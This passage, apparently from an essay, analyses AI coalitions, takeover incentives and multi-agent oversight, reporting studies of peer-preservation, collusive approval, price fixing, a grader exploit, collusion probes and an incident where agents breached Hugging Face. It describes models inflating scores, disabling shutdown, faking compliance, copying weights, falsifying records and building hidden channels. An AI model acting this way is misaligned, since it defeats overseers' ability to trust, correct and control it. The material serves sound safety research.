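In his example, one AI system designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer does not know what the checker wants, but it can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve the design. Alternatively, the designer could hide inside its design a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them, in a form that the checker can recognise but humans cannot.

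If this worked, several of Drexler's precautions would not stop it. The two systems would not need to remember each other, expect future dealings or have a separate channel, because the offer would be in the design. Humans could not block that channel without giving up the work they asked for. More critics would help only if at least one of them preferred exposing the plot to taking a share.

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that people could keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating. He doubts that this would help for long, since someone else might build stronger ones six months later, and he asks what the weak systems could do in the meantime to prevent a catastrophe. He also dislikes training AI systems to catch each other's deceptions, because it teaches them to think about minds and deception. If people must take such a risk, he would rather they built one system that thought only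 about a single engineering problem.

Drexler answers that systems Yudkowsky calls weak could be superhuman at limited tasks, such as designing equipment, planning or searching in simulation for ways to attack a defence. People could use them to build strong defences before anyone had a more dangerous system, and could draw on far more physical resources than a later attacker. Drexler adds that critics need to show that collusion would defeat every possible arrangement, not just one.

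Drexler and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether superhuman ability can come without general reasoning and lasting goals. Drexler regards intelligence as a resource that people can divide among many narrow roles. If he is right, an AI critic that finds flaws in chemical plants may have no use for half the universe. Yudkowsky expects any system capable enough to matter to understand its wider situation and pursue its own goals, in which case the critic's assigned role would be a poor guide to its behaviour. They also disagree about whether defences could be ready in time, which depends partly on how quickly stronger systems follow.

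Neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky has shown that he is right. Drexler's standard of proof is fair against the claim that collusion is inevitable, but anyone who proposes to stake human lives on a particular arrangement needs evidence that it will hold. Yudkowsky describes a mechanism for collusion but doesn't show that real neural networks could verify each other's commitments. Even among the perfectly readable programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Many of today's agents are general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular roles, which fits Drexler's picture of separate roles but not his preference for narrow systems. Experiments on collusion have so far tested systems much less capable than the ones Drexler and Yudkowsky are arguing about.

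### Could humans be the deciding partner?

AI systems may be able to form a winning coalition without human support, even if humans still hold some force. Suppose, for illustration, that control of the world takes 51 out of 100 units of force, and that three AI systems have 30 units each and humans have 10. Any two AI systems have 60 units together and can win without humans, while one AI system and humans together have only 40. Humans therefore never turn a losing group into a winning one, so their 10 units give them no power over the outcome.

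The Banzhaf index, which political scientists use for voting bodies, expresses this as a number. It counts each case in which a winning group would lose if one member left, and gives each party its share of those cases. When three AI systems hold 30 units each and humans hold 10, there are 12 such cases. Each AI system is decisive in four of them and humans in none, so the human index is 0.

Now give AI systems A and B 26 units each, and AI system C and humans 24 each. The count is as follows:

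| Winning group | Units | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 52 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 76 | A, B |
| A, B, humans | 76 | A, B |
| A, C, humans | 74 | A, C, humans |
| B, C, humans | 74 | B, C, humans |
| A, B, C, humans | 100 | none |

Again there are 12 cases. A and B are decisive in four each, and C and humans in two each. Humans therefore have a power index of one sixth, half of A's, even though they hold almost as much force as A.

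A small party can still have power. If two AI systems had 49 units each and humans had 2, any two of the three parties could win together, and each would have an index of one third. A small party's power depends on whether the others need its units to reach the threshold, so a modest shift in strength between AI systems could remove human influence even if humans kept all their units.

The model leaves out a great deal. Most importantly, it assumes that the side with more units always wins. A group with 51 units may lose to one with 49, or suffer losses that make victory worthless, and humans with 10 units might be able to destroy what the other side wants. The index also treats every possible group as equally likely. Groups that included humans would be much rarer than the count assumes if the AI systems could trust each other but not humans, and more common if some AI systems cared about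 humans. Humans are also not a single party, and some would probably join opposing sides.

### What changes when there are several AGIs

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain by seizing control from humans. The AGI earns a reward *r* in every time step while it runs. Humans shut it down with probability *p* in each step. A reward one step later is worth only a fraction *γ* as much. If the AGI accepts human control, its expected reward is

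*r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If it seizes control, it pays a cost *C* once and then runs forever, which is worth

*γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With *γ* = 0.99, *p* = 1% and *r* = 1, staying under control is worth about 50 to an AGI, and seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AGI loses by attempting it. The AGI therefore gains from a takeover if it loses less than about 49 steps of reward. Saklakov argues that if an AGI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, there is no stable peace, because humans who know this will try to shut it down first. An AGI stays peaceful if its values make it lose enough from a takeover. Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds and that both sides know each other's incentives.

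The paper offers a conjecture but no proof for the case of several AGIs. Saklakov suspects that one AGI willing to seize power could draw all the others into conflict, so peace would probably require that every advanced AGI be worse off if it attempted a takeover. Two misaligned AGIs might join forces against humans, or one might attack humans first to get ahead of the other. Even two aligned AGIs might fight over resources.

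The conjecture is less discouraging for a balance of power than it sounds, because an AGI can also lose by attempting a takeover that others are likely to stop. Suppose that a takeover can fail, that failure ends in shutdown, and that the attempt has no other downside. Under Saklakov's formula, with the numbers above, an AGI then gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is more than about 51%. Rivals could push the chance below that level by resisting or above it by joining.

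Rival systems could also make an AGI more willing to risk an attack. If another system might seize power and switch it off, the AGI's estimated risk of shutdown might rise from 1% to 10% per step. Staying peaceful would then be worth only about 9, and a 9% chance of success would be almost enough to justify an attack.

How the gain is divided also matters. If three AGIs seized control and split the reward equally, each would get at most 33, less than the 50 it could expect under human control. But they would not have to divide freedom from shutdown, so if that was all they wanted, each could have the full 99. A coalition to escape shutdown would therefore be easier to hold together than one to seize land and energy. Humans could weaken it by shutting systems down less often. At a shutdown risk of 0.1% per step, staying under human control is worth about 91, so a takeover would leave an AGI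 better off only if carrying it out used up less than 8 of the reward. However, humans would have to leave some systems running that they would rather switch off.

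## Evidence of collusion among today's AI agents

Saklakov's formulas assume that an AI system considers only its own reward when weighing a takeover. A system might also cooperate with other systems to protect them or to complete its own task. No experiment has tested a whole coalition against humans, but several studies and one serious incident bear on what such a coalition would need: a shared gain, communication, promises that members keep, a way to split the gain, and secrecy.

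### Protecting another AI system from shutdown

Suppose a company has one AI agent grade another agent's work, and shuts the second agent down if its grade is too low. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations like this. In one scenario, the agent scored 20 answers by a second agent, its "peer", and the researchers had picked answers bad enough to fail. In another, it cleared a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The agent also saw a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which summarized how well it had worked with this peer before.

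All eight models sometimes acted to save the peer against their instructions. They inflated its score, disabled the shutdown, complied only when they expected monitoring, or tried to copy its weights elsewhere. They did this more often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, but also for peers they recognised as uncooperative. If AI systems value each other's survival, they share an interest without having to negotiate. However, the peer did nothing in return, so the study tested a motive for cooperating rather than an agreement to cooperate.

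Whether the scenarios prompted this behaviour is disputed. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer and that the models learned about the relationship from documents they came across during the task (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). But the researchers wrote those documents, and in one version of the experiment the prompt itself described the relationship. A model that reads about a trusted partner and then about the partner's shutdown might infer that it was expected to rescue the partner. Some critics suspected that the models had recognised a simulation, according to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, an online article relaying an Axios report. Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models were genuinely motivated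 to preserve their peers.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the eight models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so the 99% figure is best read as the top of a range that varies with model version and settings.

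The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, people and AI systems received about the same protection, which counts against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to each other. A model that will cheat to save a human colleague's job seems unlikely to join a coalition against humans, but it also can't be trusted as an inspector.

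In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, so the tendency may weaken as models improve. The replication also measured four kinds of misconduct in one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The sum of the four rates barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0. If larger models respond the same way, training could replace obvious misconduct with kinds that are harder to see.

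### Approving each other's work without evidence

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang of Stanford University and Georgia Tech studied pairs of agents that check each other's work. In each of ten rounds, both agents did a task, such as testing code or querying a database, then exchanged messages and accepted or rejected each other's work. A rule allowed them to accept work only after reading the complete log of what the other agent had done. They could obey this rule only by rejecting everything, because they could send only about 1,000 characters a round and the average log had 5,289, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

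The reward encouraged the agents to accept the work. An agent earned 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unread earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). In that paper's own runs of the game, the work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that kept to the rule learned after most rounds that its verdict had been wrong. In the records of the original study, 98 of 100 agents running the model Qwen3.6 wrote themselves a private note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

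Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the evidence at least once in about 94% of the ten-round sequences. Luo and colleagues report this figure, as does *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), another follow-up study. Rzeczpospolita adds that the agents colluded in 66% of all rounds and that collusion became the norm in 79% of sequences. Agents running Gemini-3.7-Flash usually agreed openly to accept each other's work, while those running Claude Opus 4.6 mostly each decided to do so without discussing it.

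Neither agent had to trust the other, because accepting benefited each one whatever its partner did. The two auditors in the Prisoner's Dilemma had a harder problem, since each could gain by reporting the other. Many human clerks would probably have accepted too, and the agents did little damage, since most of the work they approved was correct and the rule was impossible to satisfy in any useful way.

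The incentive is more troubling than the behaviour, because it gets stronger as agents get better at their jobs. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the operator adds a fine for approving faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that unread approval still pays unless the fine is larger than

(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

When work is correct 87% of the time, the fine has to exceed about 11 points. When it is correct 99% of the time, the fine has to exceed 196. Very reliable agents may therefore stop checking each other if the operator punishes only their rare failures.

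### What keeps collusion going

A coalition would be easy to deal with if it dissolved as soon as the reward stopped. To test whether this happens, Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents that had already begun to collude, 15 for each of three models, and continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted work without the required log.

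| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents learn this | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point fine for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
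| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward started the collusion. The agents' memory kept it going, and removing only part of that memory usually failed to end it. Pairing a colluder with a newcomer running a different model did not reliably end it either. While the reward continued, collusion formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 such runs.

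Yet when Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faults in one agent's work, partners that had already colluded in two rounds approved only 2 of 135 faulty results. If the agents had been covering for each other, they would have kept approving. Instead, they had apparently come to accept a summary as enough evidence, and they used better evidence once they could get it.

Training can also nearly eliminate collusion. Luo and colleagues rewarded a model for having evidence for its verdict instead of for guessing correctly, and collusion fell from 65% of rounds to 1%. The trained model still accepted work when the log arrived, and it kept to the rule when its partner did not. In this game, a simple program could check whether the whole log had arrived, but most audits have no such test of whether the auditor has seen enough.

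### Fixing prices

Sellers can win customers by undercutting each other, so those who want to keep prices high have to resist a temptation that Shi, Zhang and Yang's agents never faced. In an experiment by Anthropic, between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game, and in its simplest form they expect sellers to undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

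When the agents had a private channel, one of them argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because fierce competition would also produce them, though at a lower level. Anthropic describes the result as collusion, but its brief account gives neither the prices nor the profits.

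Other work suggests that the result is not limited to Anthropic's models. Cahyono piloted a similar market with two sellers running GPT-6-Luna but abandoned it because new agents showed no habit of competing that collusion could have replaced. Cahyono also cites research by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. This somewhat supports the hope that having more AI systems makes a coalition harder to maintain.

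Price fixing is more like a real coalition than mutual approval is, because each seller gives up a quick gain and relies on the others to do the same. But the sellers had equal costs, so charging the same price was an obvious way to split the profit. Systems of unequal strength would have no such obvious way to divide what they gain.

Copies of one model may also find it easier to coordinate because they think alike. When Anthropic started 30 copies on a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. But this similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Coalitions of copies might therefore collapse as quickly as they form.

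### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation between AI agents happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart.

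According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same unreleased OpenAI research model. Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

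The agents wanted a passing score and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up this check, and the agents could have just handed in their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked.

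Their organisation became fairly elaborate. While it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing a plan. These often worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky step. After an agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had done so by 13 July. This solved only a small part of the problem of trust, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that the sender will keep its word.

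Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to gather information for the rest. Others looked for agents that were running out of time and pressed them to volunteer. One agent described such an experiment as altruistic, since the agent itself would learn nothing from the result. But many volunteers had little to lose, because their tasks were impossible or nearly over. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own ambitious version when it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. Agents also traded favours, with one promising to help another if it helped in return. METR found both self-interest and a general inclination to help peers in the agents' reasoning, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

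Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. METR's LessWrong post about the investigation describes one agent that refused because it considered the attack malicious. Drexler's argument against collusion relies on dissenters like this one, but a dissenter protects people only if it also reports the collusion to them. Since most of the agents were copies of one model, their near-unanimity is poor evidence of how a group of different models would behave.

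METR's conclusions have limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and could read only a fraction of some 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse the rest, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that the report discloses any removals that mattered to its conclusions. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations. This might explain much of their willingness to help, but the investigation did not cover that question.

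### From a shared task to a lasting coalition

The Hugging Face incident suggests that some parts of forming a coalition are easier than they seemed in theory. Hundreds of agents found each other, divided up the work and followed instructions from strangers, without needing proofs about each other's code. They attacked a company because they thought it might help them get past a check on their work, a motive that requires no desire for power. If many agents needed human approval to complete their tasks, the same motive could turn them against human oversight.

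The agents' gains were also unusually easy to share. A trick that fools a scorer works as well for 1,200 agents as for one, and two agents that approve each other's work both collect the points. By contrast, the three agents in Anthropic's programming experiment had incompatible goals and sabotaged one another. Escaping shutdown is also a gain that agents need not divide, so present evidence supports the fear that they would form a coalition to escape it more than the fear that they would form one to seize land and energy.

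It is less clear how long such a coalition could last. The agents in July worked together for a few days towards a score, and most of their activity ended when a large group of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended those runs. But a coalition may outlast its members if it leaves records behind. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had set up new ones within about two days of the tests restarting. After 13 July, another group rediscovered the main board and adopted its signing method. In Cahyono's experiment, too, collusion survived in the record of past dealings. Operators who delete the agents but keep their shared files might face the same coalition again.

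The agents hid their activity poorly. They left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could later copy them, and METR could read their reasoning. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% falsified them in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. More capable agents that considered human investigators would probably leave less evidence.

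These agents also met little determined resistance. When Hugging Face finally cut off their access, one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another told the board that its credential no longer worked. A coalition against humans would have to hold together while people shut down its members, offered some better terms and tried to turn them against each other. Neither the experiments nor the incident put agents under that kind of pressure.

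## Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged far more messages than a team of people could have read in real time. Anyone supervising groups this large will probably need AI systems to do most of the reading. In *multi-agent oversight*, AI systems check the work of other AI systems on behalf of humans, who may step in only when an overseer raises an alarm.

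Oversight by an AI system prevents harm only if the overseer notices the violation, reports it and is believed, and someone then imposes a sanction. Suppose an AI system audits a hospital where another AI system approves needless operations. The auditor may overlook them. It may also notice them and not report them; some models have inflated another system's score to save it from shutdown. The hospital's managers may dismiss the report because the approving system has a plausible explanation, or they may believe it but have no way to suspend the system. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only about 66% of the time. An auditor that noticed every violation would raise this to about 73%.

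A violation is harder to notice when it is spread over several agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members, so people may be able to monitor each agent but not the group. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which several copies of a model split an attack between them. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defenders knew which copies belonged together.

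### Why independence matters more than numbers

Adding more overseers can compensate for the unreliability of a single one. Suppose five AI overseers examine every transaction and each misses 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given violation is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

Now suppose that all five share a blind spot that covers 10% of violations. Each still misses 20% overall, which means that it misses about 11% of the violations outside the blind spot. The chance that all five miss a violation is then

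0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 10%,

some 300 times as high as before. With five more overseers, the figure for independent errors would fall to about one in ten million, while the figure for the shared blind spot would stay at 10%. Someone who tested the overseers one at a time would not see the difference, because each misses 20% in both cases.

The shared blind spot is a correlated failure, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model are prone to such failures. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their code and the players that all defected at once, Anthropic describes agents that it asked to build something impressive. Over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system that could run only a limited number of jobs.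 In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Five overseers that are copies of one model would probably fall for the same excuses, so a dishonest agent would need to find only one that works. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. But it expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

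Copies of one model can be somewhat more independent if they work in different ways. Anthropic tried two ways of using Mythos Preview agents to search open-source software for security flaws. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws. A group that coordinated through a forum and chose where to look found 266, using about four times as much computation, but missed nine of the 21 found by the agents working alone. An operator could therefore catch more problems by giving identical overseers different instructions and evidence.

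### DeepMind's hundred mathematicians

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which agents noticed and reported cheating but could not stop it. *Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe the experiment in detail.

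DeepMind asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The agents could use a public message board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library for every agent to study and closed the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit. DeepMind told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt to get around the grader would earn no credit.

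In about an hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it turn a hard conjecture into a statement that was trivially true. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents found them and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. DeepMind divided the agents by how they responded:

| Group | Share | Response |
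|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

The converts changed their minds because honesty had become a disadvantage and cheating seemed safe. They saw false proofs enter the library with no penalty, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". An agent could also work for a long time on a real proof and lose the problem to a cheat who had done almost no work.

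One whistleblower examined the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, and said it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Another built a test that confirmed the flaw, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and sent the organisers a bug report. Several suggested fixes to the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. The whistleblowers sent their complaints through a channel they believed reached the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, so it made no difference that the 24 whistleblowers outnumbered the 14 cheats. Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to follow a technical argument and halt the run.

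The agents' conduct was more encouraging than at Hugging Face, where most agents on the message board joined the attack. Of the 38 DeepMind agents that knew about the trick, 24 refused to use it. The agents were all copies of one model, so identical models do not always act alike, although DeepMind had given each agent a different mathematical persona. But DeepMind had explicitly banned cheating, and at least one whistleblower guessed that the problems were a test of its alignment. Agents may behave better when they suspect a test. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in several independent runs.

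### Open channels and graduated sanctions

DeepMind's researchers do not think repairing the grader would be enough, because agents that cheat are fast and persistent and would look for the next flaw. They recommend channels that humans and other agents can audit, procedures for settling disputes, and *graduated sanctions*, which start mild and become more severe if an agent keeps offending. They borrow these ideas from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources.

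They also warn against simply cutting off communication. According to The Indian Express, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will build hidden ones that nobody monitors. Clark describes such a case from June 2026. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to read the web but not write to it, yet they left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

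This advice seems to conflict with Drexler's, since his AI critics cannot communicate at all. The library in DeepMind's experiment supports both sides, because it gave the whistleblowers their evidence but also turned one cheat into 14. The two approaches may suit different jobs. Agents that work together for days need to share results, and they should do so in the open. An overseer that gives a single verdict on their work needs to communicate much less, and isolation makes it harder for other agents to recruit.

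Sanctions are risky because an agent that can remove a false proof can also remove a true one, or lock out its rivals, as in Anthropic's programming experiment. Graduated sanctions limit the harm from a mistaken or malicious accusation because the first penalty is small, but they take time, which the DeepMind agents did not have. One compromise would be to let agents freeze a disputed result immediately, but let only humans delete it or punish anyone.

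### Whether anyone believes the report

Even a report that reaches its audience may have no effect. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two investments. The facts all the agents shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. The groups failed because members either did not argue for what they knew or could not persuade the others to abandon an early consensus.

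Agents can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the liar by comparing reports. When the lies were most frequent, Mythos 5 decided correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic says that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would improve results on one test and worsen them on the other.

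An overseer can avoid some of this difficulty by sending evidence that others can check. The DeepMind agent that built a working test of the flaw did not need anyone to trust it, because anyone who ran the test would have seen the problem. Most violations are harder to demonstrate. For example, if an auditor suspects that two companies' agents have a tacit understanding, its only evidence may be a pattern of suspicious decisions.

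### Looking for collusion inside the models

Agents that collude in secret may leave nothing suspicious to read. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere therefore looked at their *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The method that Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, developed works roughly as follows:

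1. Four agents discuss a decision as a committee. Some of them have secret instructions to steer the vote, and the researchers record the activations of all four.
2. The researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that scores each agent by how closely its activations resemble those of a colluder.
3. They combine the four scores into one number. One option is to take the average of the two highest scores and subtract the average of the two lowest. With scores of 2.8, 2.4, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the result is 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4.
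4. If the number is above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The researchers then tried the probes on a blackjack game they had not been trained on. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code the two had invented beforehand that sounded like ordinary table talk. For each of four models, the best way of combining activations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random colluding group above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, an AI judge that read the table talk for suspicious behaviour flagged every game, including the honest ones.

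This result is impressive, but the test had only 20 colluding and 20 honest games, too few to show how often the method would raise false alarms in practice. In other scenarios, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, even the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups when the researchers allowed false alarms for 1% of honest ones. Rose and colleagues also repeated Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, in which nobody had told the agents to collude. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

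Mohsin and Rahman suggest that this weakness comes from the Oxford training data. Every colluder in the data had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To test this, they added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. A probe trained by the Oxford method could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the instruction was removed from the text that the model processed.

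They then gave agents the same invitation to collude, let each decide whether to join, and trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The probe could not rely on differences in instructions, but it still had an AUROC of 0.73, so activations contain some information about an agent's decision. It caught 45% of attempts while raising false alarms for 1% of honest groups. If only one group in a thousand colludes, then among 100,000 groups the probe would catch 45 of the 100 that collude and flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine.

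Probes may be more useful for finding a model that someone has tampered with. Mohsin and Rahman trained a tendency to collude into a model's weights, gave it no instruction to collude, and found that their best probe picked out the affected agents with an AUROC of 0.995. They caution that the probe may have responded to some other trace of the training. When the researchers told colluding agents about the probe and asked them to avoid detection, the share it caught fell from 87% to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

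Overseers still need to read what agents write, though this has limits too. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to Shi, Zhang and Yang's original records, it did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly. But in 57% of the attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's own committees, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so a reader had almost no evidence of collusion. In the Oxford repetition, an AI judge found open talk of collusion in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. That count may be so low because it covered the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections. An overseer that reads only the explanations could miss an agreement made in the messages.

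### Who oversees the overseers?

An AI overseer may also be mistaken or dishonest, and so may a second overseer assigned to watch the first. The chain of overseers therefore has to end in something people can check without relying on any of the AI systems in it.

People can oversee AI systems without repeating all their work. Checking a proof, for example, is much easier than finding one, and a simple program can do it. But the DeepMind agents got past such a program by changing the meaning of the statement they had to prove. People therefore also have to understand what the program checks and whether that is what they wanted to know.

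People can also check a random sample of an overseer's decisions. If they carefully check 1% of the files it approves, and it has wrongly approved 300, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works well against the habitual collusion in the hospital, provided that people can recognise a bad file. But if an overseer approves a single file that hands over control of a power grid, that file has a 99% chance of escaping the check, so people would have to examine every decision of that kind themselves.

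People can also test overseers by planting violations. Giving all five overseers the same violation shows whether they miss it together, which testing each one separately would not. This method finds only the blind spots people thought to test for, and an overseer may recognise the test.

All of these checks depend on accurate records and on the ability to act. Since some of the Hugging Face agents were willing to falsify their own records, logs should be kept where neither the overseers nor the agents they watch can alter them. Alarms also have to reach a person who can stop a system without the help of another AI system, and operators should rehearse responding to them.

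Overseers from several developers would probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from one developer or had the same basic architecture. But more accurate models also shared more errors, so the benefit of mixing developers may shrink as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend, and found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

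Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with confidence. Some of these may not have been real errors, since the human raters who set the standard sometimes disagreed with each other.

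Using agents from several developers also makes it harder to look inside the models. To examine a whole group, a probe needs the activations of every agent in it, and only the developer has access to a closed model's activations. A bank that uses closed models from three companies therefore cannot run the probe itself. Each company would have to test its own agents and share the scores, or all three would have to give an outside inspector access. If the models' weights were public, the bank could run the probe without anyone's permission.

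## Property rights and law shared by humans and AI systems

AI systems that do business with each other will need rules about who owns what and what happens when someone breaks a promise. One proposal is to extend existing human law to AI systems, so that they can own property, sign contracts and sue, as companies do. Supporters argue that humans could then live safely among far more capable AI systems, because those systems would need the same law to deal with each other.

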